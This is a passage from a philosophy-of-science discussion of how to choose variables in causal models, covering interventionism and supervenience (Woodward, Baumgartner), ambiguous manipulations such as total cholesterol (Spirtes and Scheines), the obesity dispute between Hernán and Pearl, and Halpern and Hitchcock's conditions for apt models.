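The switch now counts as a cause, because if RT is held at its actual value of 0 and S is set to 0, LT is also 0, so no train is on either track and none arrives. But Halpern and Hitchcock point out that LT and RT are arguably not independent, since one train can't be on both tracks at once.

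The verdict depends on LT = RT = 0, which could happen if the train broke down before the switch, so it does not come directly from a meaningless intervention. The set still fails the test, because the model also assigns an outcome (the train arrives) to the impossible combination LT = RT = 1.

If the modeler wants to represent trouble on the tracks, Halpern and Hitchcock recommend variables for that: LB = 1 if something blocks the left track and RB = 1 if something blocks the right. The train arrives if the track it takes is clear:

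A = S·(1 − LB) + (1 − S)·(1 − RB)

All combinations of S, LB and RB are possible, since either track could be blocked, or both, or neither.

| Variables besides A | Is every combination possible? | Does throwing the switch cause the arrival? |
|---|---|---|
| S | Yes | No |
| S, LT, RT | No, if there is only one train | Yes |
| S, LB, RB | Yes | Yes, unless the definition of cause excludes unusual contingencies |

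In the last row, the variables for blocked tracks pass the test, but they don't by themselves give the answer people expect, which is that throwing the switch did not cause the train to arrive. If the right track had been blocked, throwing the switch would have determined whether the train arrived, so the definition of actual cause that Halpern and Hitchcock start from allows it to count as a cause. Although nothing blocked the right track in the story, Halpern and Hitchcock can avoid this verdict only by changing the definition to ignore contingencies less normal than what actually happened.

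### What the modeler lets vary

McDonald argues that separate variables for the two tracks are not simply wrong, because there could have been a second train, and then both tracks could have been occupied at once. "Left track occupied" and "right track occupied" belong in a single variable if the modeler holds the number of trains at one, since they then exclude each other, but in separate variables if that number can vary. A second train is both logically and metaphysically possible, so specifying the kind of possibility isn't enough to decide whether the two are distinct. The modeler also has to say which facts about the situation may change.

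A pair of lamps shows more clearly how the choice of variables depends on which changes are assumed to be possible. A single switch lights the first lamp in its upper position and the second in its lower one. A single piece of copper wire closes one circuit or the other, so the lamps can't both be on. McDonald notes that if this wiring is fixed, the lamps must share a variable. But if an electrician could add another piece of wire and change nothing else, the lamps must have separate variables.

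McDonald calls such a range of possibilities a modal profile. It consists of the ways a situation could have gone while certain facts about it stay the same. McDonald argues that whether a model accurately represents a situation depends on this profile as well as on the situation, so modelers should specify the profile when they say what their variables stand for.

Whether a variable's values are exhaustive also depends on the profile. A variable for the color of a bell pepper might need only the colors bell peppers come in (purple, green, yellow, orange and red), or it might need every color that anything could have. The profile also affects whether an equation is true, since an equation that is true of the peppers in a shop may be false of a pepper someone has painted blue.

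This is awkward for any theory on which one event causes another if at least one accurate model shows that it does. Such a theory lets a modeler choose which background facts to hold fixed, and some choices give strange causes. In an example that McDonald develops, the Queen asks the Prince to water her plant, and he eats biscuits instead. The greenhouse is open and biscuits are out only from 12:00 to 12:20, and the greenhouse is twenty minutes' run from the biscuits. If the modeler holds these facts fixed and sets aside the chance that the Prince does neither, "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant" can be the two values of one variable. The plant dies if he eats biscuits and lives if he waters it, so on such a theory eating biscuits causes the plant to die.

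Some philosophers would exclude such models by allowing only "serious" possibilities. This would also help with omissions. Your plants would have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but few people would call her a cause of their death. If her watering them isn't a serious possibility, no acceptable model includes it. McDonald points out that someone who thinks actual causation is independent of human minds then has to say what makes a possibility serious without mentioning what people care about. Someone who thinks only the underlying causal structure is mind-independent can accept that people decide which possibilities are serious.

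McDonald leaves open whether some modal profiles are correct and others wrong. A theory of events might settle this, for instance by specifying which changes an event could survive. Without one, the relativity remains, but modelers still can't say whatever they like about the train. Once the number of trains is fixed, the fact that only one track is occupied doesn't depend on the modeler's choices.

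Switching to blocked tracks also does not remove the relativity entirely. If a modeler assumed that exactly one tree could fall that day, "left track blocked" and "right track blocked" would exclude each other as well. The practical advantage of LB and RB is that hardly anyone would hold the number of fallen trees fixed, whereas it is natural to hold the number of trains fixed. When variables pass the test under every profile someone might reasonably have in mind, the modeler doesn't need to choose between them.

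### Variables at two levels

The most disputed kind of overlap between variables is supervenience. X supervenes on Y when X cannot differ unless Y differs. The temperature of a gas supervenes on the motions of its molecules, but the motions do not supervene on the temperature, because many different motions give the same temperature. GDP likewise supervenes on what individual people and firms produce, and an AI system's policy supervenes on its weights and the code that runs them.

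If Y having the value y is one way for X to have the value x, then no intervention can keep Y at y and give X some other value. A set that contains both variables therefore fails independent manipulability. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for minds and brains, because it seems to threaten the idea that thoughts have physical effects.

The best-known version of the threat is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. Suppose that mental states supervene on physical states but aren't identical to them, as non-reductive physicalism holds, and that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Then if a decision causes an arm to move, the movement has two causes, the decision and a brain state sufficient to produce it. Kim found it implausible that everything people do is overdetermined like this, and concluded that, on these assumptions, the mental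 state has no effect.

Several philosophers thought Woodward's theory could solve the problem, since it explains causation by what would happen under interventions and has no rule against overdetermination. Suppose that neuron A makes neurons B and C fire, and that either one is enough to make neuron D fire. D's firing is always overdetermined. But an experimenter can stimulate B while keeping C quiet, and C while keeping B quiet, so both can be causes.

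Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that Woodward's theory makes things worse for mental causes. His example is a man called Shamus, who believes that speculative investments are about to pay well and reaches for the phone to call his banker. Let B stand for the belief, N for the state of his brain and R for the reaching. The argument runs:

1. B causes R only if an intervention on B with respect to R is possible. This comes from Woodward's definition of a cause.
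2. Such an intervention must be statistically independent of any cause of R that works by a route bypassing B. This comes from Woodward's definition of an intervention.
3. B supervenes on N and is not identical to N. So B can't change unless N does, and since supervenience is not a causal relation, neither one causes the other.
4. N is a cause of R.
5. By 3 and 4, N affects R by a route that bypasses B.
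6. By 3, anything that changes B goes along with a change in N, so by 2 and 5 it is not an intervention on B with respect to R.
7. By 1, B does not cause R.

The belief also fails because Woodward's definition of a direct cause requires varying B while keeping the other variables fixed, including N, and premise 3 rules this out.

Baumgartner's premises are weaker than Kim's. He doesn't need to assume that overdetermination is rare or that N is sufficient for the movement, only that N makes some difference to it. His argument also applies beyond minds, because B could be any property that supervenes on a cause of the effect. If it works, the temperature of a gas doesn't cause any of the effects that its molecules' motions cause. Most sciences study variables that supervene on something smaller, so it is important to find the mistake.

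By Woodward's definition, talking to Shamus is not an intervention on his belief, even though people change each other's beliefs all the time. If someone tells Shamus that a credit crunch has made these investments worthless, his arm relaxes. But telling him this changes his brain state as well as his belief, and his brain state is another cause of the movement.

### Is the claim false, or does it have no answer?

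One response is that the definitions were never meant for a set like {B, N, R}. Woodward wrote in 2008 that if an intervention is impossible for logical, conceptual or perhaps metaphysical reasons, then a causal claim about it is "illegitimate or ill-defined." On this view, a variable set must be independently manipulable before anyone can ask causal questions about it, and the exclusion argument tries to answer a causal question that has no answer.

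Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, shows that this is a change to the theory. The wording of Woodward's 2003 definition of a direct cause leaves room for several readings, which differ about impossible interventions:

- If the definition is a conditional (if someone intervenes on X, then Y changes), it is trivially true whenever intervention is impossible. Everything would then cause itself, since nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself.
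- If the definition asserts that there is a possible intervention and that Y changes under it, then "X causes Y" is false whenever intervention is impossible. Baumgartner thinks this is what Woodward meant in 2003, and the exclusion argument uses it.
- On the 2008 view, "X causes Y" is neither true nor false in these cases.

The 2008 view blocks the exclusion argument, but non-reductive physicalists also want "the belief caused the movement" to be true, and the view doesn't establish that. Baumgartner points out that it also has the odd effect of making "everything causes itself" ill-defined, when most philosophers would simply call it false.

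A modeler might drop N, since the trouble comes from having B and N in the same set. The philosopher Markus Eronen proposed something like this because a set with both variables violates the causal Markov condition if it omits no common cause. The violation occurs because B and N are correlated and neither causes the other. The smaller set {B, R} contains no overlap and passes every test so far.

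Baumgartner replies that dropping N from the model doesn't help, because Woodward's definition of an intervention isn't relative to a variable set. Talking to Shamus changes his brain whether or not the model includes N. The definition could be made relative, so that an intervention need only be independent of the other causes in the set. But then some confounded experiments would count as interventions. One is the case of the experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure before deciding where to put the barometer needle. In a set that contains only the experimenter's action, the needle and the storm, this would count as an intervention on the needle, and the needle would come out as a cause of storms. The definition has to consider causes outside the model to exclude confounding, so it also has to consider Shamus's brain state when N is dropped.

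### Woodward's revised conditions

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011, in print 2015), Woodward argues instead that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what an experimenter should hold fixed. It makes sense to hold fixed ordinary common causes, such as atmospheric pressure, but not the things that X supervenes on, because no experiment on X could hold those fixed.

He accordingly adds exceptions to his definitions. As Baumgartner reconstructs them, an intervention I on X with respect to Y still has to cause X and to override X's usual causes, and in addition:

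- Every directed path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.
- I is statistically independent of every cause of Y, except causes that lie on one of those paths.

The definition of a direct cause has a matching exception. When intervening on X, the experimenter holds fixed every other variable in the set except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition.

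These changes make it possible to intervene on Shamus's belief. Telling him about the credit crunch changes N as well as B, but the exception allows this because B supervenes on N. If his arm then relaxes, the belief is a cause of the movement. The experimenter who checks the pressure still doesn't count as intervening on the needle, because the needle's position doesn't supervene on the pressure. Since the exceptions are part of the definitions, the definitions now apply even to the set {B, N, R}, which fails independent manipulability.

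Woodward's main argument for the change is that scientists already work this way. Suppose a researcher tests whether a drug cures a disease. Nobody can vary whether a patient gets the drug while keeping the chemical makeup of what the patient swallows fixed, but no sensible researcher would conclude that the drug has no effect. He makes a similar argument using quantities that are sums of others. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, takes the same position and notes that the stricter demand would make every higher-level variable causally inert.

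Baumgartner questions the comparison with sums. A sum is nothing more than the quantities in it, so it has no separate influence that they could hide. Non-reductive physicalists say that a belief is something more than a brain state. If so, the brain state might cause the behavior while the belief causes nothing, and no experiment could detect this, because the two always change together. Some non-reductive physicalists also claim that mental states have causal powers that their physical realizations lack. No intervention on Shamus could show that, since any change in his arm that follows a change in his belief also follows a change in his brain.

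Much of this disagreement is about what a causal claim means. If "the belief caused the movement" means that changing the belief, in whatever way beliefs can change, would change the movement, then Woodward's revised definition captures the claim and the case of Shamus supports it. If it means that the belief contributes something in addition to the brain, then the revised definition doesn't capture it, and Baumgartner is right that experiments can't establish it. Scientists choosing variables usually need only the first claim.

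For that purpose, the dispute leaves a fairly simple rule. A model can contain the belief or the brain state. If it contains both, the modeler shouldn't hold one fixed to find the effect of the other, and shouldn't interpret their correlation as causal. The rule doesn't determine whether to use the belief or the brain state, and it assumes that the different brain states behind one belief have similar enough effects for "changing the belief" to have a single meaning.

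### A statistical version of the test

These criteria concern which combinations of values are possible, but a researcher can observe only which ones occur in the data. A combination that never occurs may be impossible or just rare. The philosopher David Danks suggested to Woodward a more practical form of independent manipulability for models in which each variable has its own background factor, often called a noise term. He proposed choosing variables whose noise terms are at least roughly independent of each other, and perhaps also of the parents in the same equation. Noise then acts like a series of small natural interventions, each nudging one variable without nudging the rest. Some machine learning methods for finding causal structure already assume this independence.

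Danks's statistical version is stricter than the original in one way, because it rejects C and D for having correlated noise terms even though they pass the test of possible combinations. But as in the particle example, it can't always choose between the positions and their sum and difference. If the positions are normally distributed with equal variances, their sum and difference also have independent noise.

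Requiring independent noise terms doesn't handle supervenience well. If Shamus's brain state fully determines his belief, the belief's noise term is always zero, which makes it trivially independent of every other term. To exclude the belief, a researcher would also have to require every variable to have some noise, but that would exclude ordinary effects that their causes fully determine, such as the fire in the forest model.

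Correlated noise can also have a harmless explanation. Suppose storms tend to bring down trees on both of the train's tracks. LB and RB are logically distinct, and a work crew could clear or block either track separately, but the noise terms of LB and RB are correlated because the storm affects both. Adding a variable for the storm makes the remaining noise independent. No added variable would do the same for C and D, which have no common cause.

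## Ambiguous manipulations

A set of variables can pass the tests for overlap and still include one whose effect has no single value. For example, a set that includes total cholesterol can pass if it leaves out the two kinds of cholesterol that make up the total. But changing total cholesterol still means changing one kind or the other, and the effect on the patient may depend on which one changes.

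Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, point out that the standard theories assume this problem does not arise. The theories define interventions differently, but in all of them it makes no difference how someone sets a variable, as long as they set only that variable. The notation do(X = x) therefore specifies a value but no method. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when its target value does not determine the values of the underlying variables that have the causal effects.

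### Two kinds of cholesterol

In their simplified example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Each is either low or high. In the population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is low when both kinds are low, medium when exactly one is high, and high when both are. The risks are invented:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
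|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | .48 | .4 |
| Low | High | Medium | .32 | .8 |
| High | Low | Medium | .12 | .1 |
| High | High | High | .08 | .3 |

Multiplying each share by its risk and adding the results gives a risk of about .48 for the whole population. Suppose researchers can measure only total cholesterol. Among people with a medium total, they will find a risk of

(.32 × .8 + .12 × .1) / .44 ≈ .61,

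compared with .4 for people with a low total and .3 for people with a high one. Medium looks like the worst level to have.

If people are moved to a medium total, their risk depends on how they get there. It is .8 if they have low HDL and high LDL, and .1 if they have high HDL and low LDL, compared with .48 for the population. The .61 risk among people with a medium total is an average of these two risks, and it is closer to .8 only because 73% of those people happen to have high LDL.

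Nothing in the example confounds the relationship between cholesterol and heart disease, and collecting more data on total cholesterol would only make the estimate of .61 more precise. Dong points out that the ambiguity in a similar example also remains without confounding or random error.

Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer the question "What is the effect on heart disease of setting total cholesterol to medium?" A researcher could report both .1 and .8, assign a probability to each way of reaching a medium total, answer "can't tell," or report just one of the numbers without mentioning that there are others. They consider the last answer misleading, and it is the one a randomized trial would produce.

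### Why a randomized trial would hide the problem

Suppose a drug raises HDL and lowers LDL, so that everyone who takes it ends up with medium total cholesterol. Researchers give it to a random half of their patients. The treated patients have a heart disease risk of .1 and the untreated patients .48, so the trial seems to show that a medium total prevents most heart disease. Another team tests a drug that lowers HDL and raises LDL. Patients who take it also end up with a medium total, but their risk is .8, and the team concludes that a medium total is dangerous.

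The conclusions drawn from both trials are correct about the drugs but wrong about total cholesterol. Randomization makes the two groups alike in everything except the treatment, which removes confounding by the patients' age, diet or genes, but it can't separate the effects of the different things the treatment changes. Everyone on the first drug reaches a medium total in the same way, so that trial's data give no sign that there is another way to reach it, and repeating the trial with the same drug would confirm the result.

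The problem can show up when researchers compare trials that used different methods. In the example, experiments with different low-cholesterol diets disagree because the diets change HDL and LDL in different proportions. But such disagreement has other possible explanations, and a researcher who has never heard of HDL and LDL may look for a flaw in one of the experiments.

### When the method matters

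A realization of a value is one particular lower-level way of having it. A medium total has two realizations here. If a method m brings about realization r in a share w(r) of cases, and has no side effects, then

P(Y | X set to x by method m) = Σ w(r) · P(Y | do(r)),

where the sum runs over all the realizations r of x. For a medium total, any risk from .1 to .8 is possible, depending on the weights. A method that produced the two realizations equally often would give .45. If a method produced the high-LDL realization in more than about 55% of cases, it would do more harm than leaving people alone. The observed .61 is the right prediction only for a method that happens to produce the two in the same proportions as the population. VanderWeele and Hernán, epidemiologists who work on treatments that come in several versions, define effects in this way, by fixing in advance how often each version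 occurs.

If P(Y | do(r)) is the same for every realization, the weights make no difference, and Spirtes and Scheines call the effect of X on Y determinate. In another version of their example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total and is .1 when the total is low, .3 when it is medium and .8 when it is high. Setting the total to medium now gives a risk of .3 however someone does it.

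Even in this version, the effect on other diseases can be indeterminate. Spirtes and Scheines add two more diseases, one for each kind of cholesterol. Disease 1 has a probability of .9 in people with high HDL and .2 in people with low HDL. Disease 2 has a probability of .8 in people with high LDL and .3 in people with low LDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a Disease 1 risk of .9 if HDL is high and LDL is low, but .2 if HDL is low and LDL is high. So there is no general fact about whether total cholesterol is a well-defined variable, only about whether its effect on a particular outcome is determinate.

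Averages can be more ambiguous than sums like this one, because even the direction of causation can depend on how an average is changed. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) has a toy model with four variables, in which X1 affects Y1 and Y2 affects X2. Suppose X is a shop's spending on advertising and Y is its sales. In shop 1, advertising brings in customers, while in shop 2, the owner spends whatever sales allow on advertising. A researcher studies only the averages over both shops. Raising average advertising raises average sales if the money goes to shop 1, but not if it goes to shop 2. Raising average sales raises average advertising only if the extra sales are in shop 2. The paper concludes that neither average allows a well-defined intervention.

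The same problem can affect the incentives in an influence diagram. In the recommender example, the system had an incentive to change the reader's opinions because a political post got 2 clicks from a polarized reader and would have got 0 from an unpolarized one. But a reader can be unpolarized because politics bores them, or because they follow it closely and haven't taken a side. If the bored reader gives the post 0 clicks and the one who follows politics gives it 2, then the system has an incentive to change the reader's opinions under the first reading of "unpolarized" but not under the second, even though the graph is the same.

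### What researchers can infer from data

Suppose researchers who don't know about HDL and LDL measure total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and Disease 2 in a large population. They run a search algorithm based on statistical independencies and allow for hidden common causes. Spirtes and Scheines work out which conclusions the researchers can draw if they assume that every manipulation is unambiguous, and which they can still draw without that assumption. Each entry below gives the effect of the first variable on the second.

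| Effect in question | Method matters for heart disease: assuming no ambiguity | Method matters: allowing ambiguity | Only the total matters: assuming no ambiguity | Only the total matters: allowing ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol on Disease 1 or 2 | None | Can't tell | None | Can't tell |
| Heart disease on Disease 1 or 2 | None | Can't tell | None | None |
| Total cholesterol on heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Equals the observed risk | Equals the observed risk |
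| Heart disease on total cholesterol | Can't tell | Can't tell | None | None |
| Disease 1 on Disease 2, or the reverse | None | None | None | None |
| Disease 1 or 2 on total cholesterol or heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

In the top row, raising total cholesterol from low to high means raising HDL from low to high, which raises the probability of Disease 1 from .2 to .9. A researcher who assumes there is no ambiguity will wrongly conclude that total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1.

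The algorithm makes this mistake because Disease 1 and Disease 2 are independent, while each is correlated with total cholesterol. If total cholesterol were an ordinary common cause of the two diseases, they would be correlated, so the algorithm infers that total cholesterol can't be a cause of either one. This inference would be sound if total cholesterol acted as a unit, but HDL causes one disease and LDL causes the other.

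When only total cholesterol matters for heart disease, knowing whether a person has Disease 1 or 2 doesn't help to predict heart disease among people with the same total. Together with the independence of Diseases 1 and 2, this shows that total cholesterol affects heart disease, and by how much, even if manipulations may be ambiguous.

When the method matters, Disease 1 does help predict heart disease, because it is a clue to a person's HDL. With the numbers above, among people with a medium total, the risk of heart disease is about .36 for those with Disease 1 and about .77 for those without it. A researcher could notice this gap without having heard of HDL, although a hidden common cause could also produce such a gap.

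Search algorithms usually assume that an independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph, not from a numerical coincidence. In this example, though, the effect of a medium total is determinate only because two risks are exactly equal, which the graph doesn't guarantee. The usual assumption would therefore rule out determinate effects, so Spirtes and Scheines relax it to allow this kind of equality.

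In these two cases, existing algorithms still work if researchers reinterpret the output more cautiously. But if Disease 1 and Disease 2 are correlated, and independent given some third measured variable, no simple reinterpretation is both reliable and informative. In every such case that Spirtes and Scheines had examined, the data contained a warning sign, and the algorithm could output "can't tell." They had not proved that there would always be one.

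### Detecting an ill-defined variable

Casini and colleagues look for a more positive test, one that could identify total cholesterol as the culprit. They show that an algorithm that assumes there are no hidden common causes would go further wrong than in the table, and infer that both diseases cause total cholesterol:

Disease 1 → total cholesterol ← Disease 2

Independence tests alone can't distinguish this graph from the true situation, because both produce the same independencies. The two differ in their background factors, which Casini and colleagues call shocks. An ordinary effect has its own shock from other influences. Total cholesterol has none, because it is exactly the sum of HDL and LDL. The shock to HDL also affects Disease 1, and the shock to LDL also affects Disease 2.

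Independent component analysis can find out which shocks reach which variables. Casini and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a variable Y is ill-defined relative to the set {X, Y, Z} if

1. X and Z are independent of each other,
2. both are correlated with Y, and they become dependent on each other once Y is known, and
3. no shock reaches Y alone.

The test's result depends on which other variables the researchers measure. Suppose they measure dairy consumption, which raises LDL, in place of Disease 2. The shock to LDL now reaches total cholesterol but no other measured variable, so condition 3 fails. An ordinary search again gets the graph wrong, inferring that Disease 1 causes total cholesterol. Casini and colleagues' method can still show that dairy consumption is well-defined, but it can only identify total cholesterol and Disease 1 as possibly ill-defined. More measurements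 might settle the matter.

The method also assumes that every ordinary variable has some noise. The fire in the forest model has none, and it meets all three conditions even though it is a good variable. Measurement error causes the opposite problem. If a laboratory measures total cholesterol imprecisely, the error is a shock that affects only the measurement, and the test no longer flags total cholesterol. The method therefore suits quantities computed from others, such as GDP or total imports, better than quantities measured with an instrument.

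### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem for years, mostly over obesity. Many observational studies have estimated a strong effect of obesity on mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008) object in *Does obesity shorten life?* that these studies compare people with different body mass indexes without specifying how anyone would change a person's index. Different ways of changing it might lead to different mortality, even if they gave the same person the same index.

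Their objection uses the potential-outcomes framework, which many medical and social scientists prefer to causal graphs. This framework assigns each person an outcome for each treatment they could receive, and researchers observe only one of these outcomes. To learn anything from the observed outcomes, they have to assume consistency, meaning that someone who actually has X = x has the same outcome they would have had if an intervention had set X to x. If several such interventions exist and lead to different outcomes, the assumption is not well defined. Hernán and Taubman conclude that researchers who want to inform policy may do better to study lifestyle behaviors that people can change.

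Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that this confuses the effect of obesity with the effect of the means of changing it. Exercise affects the heart in ways that don't involve body fat, and those are effects of exercise, not of obesity. On his view, do(obesity = x) describes a minimal change, as if nature altered the fat in a person's body and left everything else alone, including diet and exercise.

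Pearl also argues that consistency is a theorem of structural equation models rather than an assumption, since setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Researchers need to assume it only if they identify "X is x" with a particular treatment that brings it about.

He argues that scientists need effects of this kind. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, but it still makes sense to ask how tire pressure affects the smoothness of a ride. Researchers can vary cigarette advertising more easily than smoking, but they want to know the effect of smoking, because it is a stable biological fact that carries over to places where advertising works differently. And someone who knew that obesity affected nothing they cared about could reject every drug whose only benefit was to reduce it, without testing each one.

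These arguments answer the objection from side effects but not the cholesterol case, as Pearl partly concedes. He agrees that body mass index is only a coarse proxy, and says that obesity should ideally be a list of many factors. If X is that full list, do(X = x) sets every factor, so the intervention is unambiguous. He also discusses instructions such as "paint the wall red or blue," which in his framework generally give a range of values instead of one. Setting total cholesterol to medium is an instruction of this type, so by his account its effect on heart disease is a range from .1 to .8.

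The theorem doesn't help here either. It guarantees consistency only within a model, where the equation for heart disease takes total cholesterol as an input and returns one number. If the real risk depends on HDL and LDL separately, the equation describes the body poorly even though the model is consistent.

*On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* (VanderWeele, 2018) proposes a definition that stays closer to Hernán and Taubman's framework but doesn't mention any treatment. The hypothetical intervention is the supposition that X = x. It is well-defined for a given outcome, value and population if each person then has a unique outcome, or a unique probability distribution over outcomes. Pearl regards this as compatible with his own approach, but he and VanderWeele disagree about cases such as the temperature of a town. VanderWeele thinks wind and air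 pressure might also have to be different for the temperature to be different, whereas Pearl would hold them at their current values and change only the temperature.

### Side effects and mixed causes

Dong separates the two issues that run together in this dispute. An intervention on X is well-defined for studying the effect on Y if it meets two conditions:

1. The effect of X on Y is sufficiently well-defined under ideal interventions, including ones that people can only conceive of.
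2. With the data and knowledge available, researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they have, directly or indirectly.

Total cholesterol fails condition 1 with respect to heart disease because even an ideal intervention on it must produce some particular mix of LDL and HDL, and different mixes can affect the disease differently. The remedy is to replace the variable, usually with its components. Holding LDL fixed while changing the total doesn't help, because that just changes HDL.

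Obesity may meet condition 1 and have trouble only with condition 2. Exercise and diet affect mortality in ways that don't involve body fat, so neither is an ideal intervention on body fat. Dong calls such interventions ham-handed. Their side effects introduce bias, which researchers can sometimes subtract.

Suppose a trial of exercise and a trial of diet produce the same weight loss, but exercise lowers mortality by 5 percentage points and diet by 3. Obesity can still have a consistent effect on mortality if the trials differ only in their side effects. For example, suppose other studies show that exercise lowers mortality by 3 points in people whose weight stays the same, and that diet lowers it by 1. Assuming the effects add, the weight loss accounts for 2 points in both trials.

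Whether real obesity works like this depends on how excess fat tissue causes disease. If it does so in very different ways in different people, the effect itself is ill-defined. Dong objects that Hernán and Taubman's argument leaves out this question, which is the one that matters for choosing the variable. But if nobody can separate the side effects in practice, interventions on obesity fail condition 2, and Hernán and Taubman's advice to study lifestyle instead is reasonable.

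The statistician Paul Holland used a stricter criterion, under which only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. A drug meets this criterion because an experimenter can define it and administer it independently of the patient, while obesity does not because it is an attribute of the person. Dong thinks this excludes too much, since scientists routinely and successfully study the effects of attributes such as mass and chemical composition.

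An effect can also be ill-defined because the same value of X has different effects in different settings. Ecologists have found that more diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable. But two habitats with the same number of species can differ in how those species interact, and so in how stable they are. Dong accepts biodiversity as a cause of stability as long as researchers compare ecosystems with similar interactions. The effects of nearly every variable in medicine or social science depend on the setting to some extent, so requiring the same effect everywhere would leave these sciences with almost no causes to study.

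A variable can also be suitable for one question and unsuitable for a similar-sounding one. Suppose a person's sex has a well-defined total effect on their choice of college major. Researchers might also want the direct effect, with social bias held fixed. Dong doubts that they could learn this effect from data on a society where the bias is always present.

### Contested concepts

Everyone can agree on the list of realizations for cholesterol, but for some other variables people disagree about what belongs on the list. Dong's main example is race, which some people think is biological, some think is a social category, and some think is both. Intervening on a person's race might then mean changing their genes, their upbringing, the way other people treat them, or some combination of these.

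There is probably no set of genes that all members of a race share and that nobody else has, so even someone who thinks of race as biological would not know which genes to change. There is also a dispute about whether a person's race depends by definition on their parents' race. If it does, nobody can change a person's race without changing their parents' race too. If it doesn't, the parents' race is an ordinary cause, and an intervention can cut the connection. The causal graph therefore depends on which concept of race the researcher has in mind.

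The ambiguity of race is a deeper problem than that of total cholesterol. A researcher who can't determine the effect of a medium level of total cholesterol can at least report that the risk lies between .1 and .8. Researchers who don't agree on what counts as changing someone's race have no agreed range to report, and Dong doubts that more evidence would give them one. Pearl treats sex, race and obesity alike, because he counts a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it. Dong thinks this underestimates the difference, and recommends that researchers avoid using race as a cause unless they first make clear what they mean by it.

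The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi defends the view that race can be a cause by imagining a society with two racial groups whose members are alike in education, experience and everything else that affects wages. He argues that if one group still earns less, race must be the cause. Dong answers that the concept of race is clear in this society only because the differences that make race hard to define are missing. Actual racial groups differ in many ways, so the result may not apply to what people ordinarily mean by race.

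Narrowing the variable has the same drawback. Changing the name on a job application is a clear manipulation that can show whether employers treat applicants differently. But it changes what an employer infers from a name, so studying the effects of race on a person's schooling or health would require other variables.

Greene (2018) argues that the problem is widespread in the social sciences. She calls a concept nomadic when people disagree about what can reasonably fall within its scope, and thinks such concepts are the main reason social scientists have found so few laws. She also argues that they cause problems for counterfactual reasoning. Poverty is a possible example. To say what would happen if a family were not poor, a researcher has to decide whether that means a higher income, better housing or the chance to take part in ordinary social life. Giving a family money might achieve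 one of these and not the others.

Greene suggests looking for laws by studying behavior that isn't intentional, since explanations in terms of people's intentions often use nomadic concepts. That would mean giving up many of the questions people want social science to answer. An individual study can usually just state which version of the concept its variable measures and limit its conclusions to that version.

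### How much ambiguity is too much

Outside physics, different realizations of a variable rarely have exactly the same effects, so in practice researchers ask whether the differences are large enough to matter. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, requires only that versions of an exposure not differ meaningfully in their effect on the outcome.

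Medicine has many borderline cases. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* deals with liver transplants. Donated livers differ in quality, so "has a transplant" has several versions, and a patient's prospects may depend on which liver they get. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses EXACT, a trial that compared rehabilitation with advice alone. The trial's researchers wanted to know how much of rehabilitation's effect on patients' leg function came from increased physical activity, which they classified as low or high. This required assuming that every way of reaching a given activity level has the same effect on the leg. According to the paper, this assumption was at best approximately true.

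Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, propose a way to calculate how much such differences matter. In their invented example, half the golfers on a short hole use a putter for their second shot and half use an iron. Of those who putt, 10% finish the hole in two shots or fewer, compared with 1% of those who use an iron. Better golfers are more likely to be in a position to putt, but under the example's assumptions, the gap is still between 5 and 43 percentage points after allowing for differences between golfers.

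But golfers usually putt because their first shot landed on the green. The ball's position is a hidden version of "putting," and it affects the score directly. Knaeble and colleagues represent this with a number, K. For each club, they take a golfer's chance of a low score when the club was chosen naturally and subtract the chance if someone had forced the golfer to use it. K is this difference for the putter minus the same difference for the iron, averaged over golfers. The true effect then lies between 5 − K and 43 − K percentage points. They judge that K could plausibly be 5 or more, in which case putting may not help.

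Their method doesn't determine K, so researchers have to estimate it from what they know about the subject. In the cholesterol example, someone who had never heard of HDL and LDL would have no basis for an estimate. The method is most useful when researchers can already name the versions but haven't measured them, as with the position of a golf ball or the quality of a donated liver.

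## Halpern and Hitchcock's conditions for an apt model

Total cholesterol is a problematic variable because it combines things with different effects, but a model whose variables are all well-defined can still give wrong answers if it omits something important or if its variables have too few values. An apt model is a suitable basis for causal claims about a given situation, for a given purpose. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock discuss how a modeler can justify calling a model apt. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident needs such a justification, and the opposing lawyer needs to know which objections to it are fair.

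Halpern and Hitchcock don't think there is one correct set of variables. After a car crash, a traffic engineer may blame the road, a sociologist the nearby pub and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup, and a suitable model can support each answer. Still, some choices of variables are bad, and they show this by writing down the equations that a choice leads to and finding what those equations get wrong about observations or interventions.

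### Which contingencies count

Several of their examples depend on which contingencies the definition of an actual cause allows. The full definition, from Halpern and Pearl, sorts the variables into a causal path, which includes the cause and the effect, and the variables off that path. An event X = x is an actual cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the effect both happen.
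2. There is a way of sorting the variables, a set of contingency values for the off-path variables, and another value x′ for X, such that
   - the effect does not happen when X = x′ and the off-path variables have their contingency values, and
   - the effect does happen when X = x, even if only some of the off-path variables have their contingency values, and even if someone puts any of the path variables back to the values they actually had.
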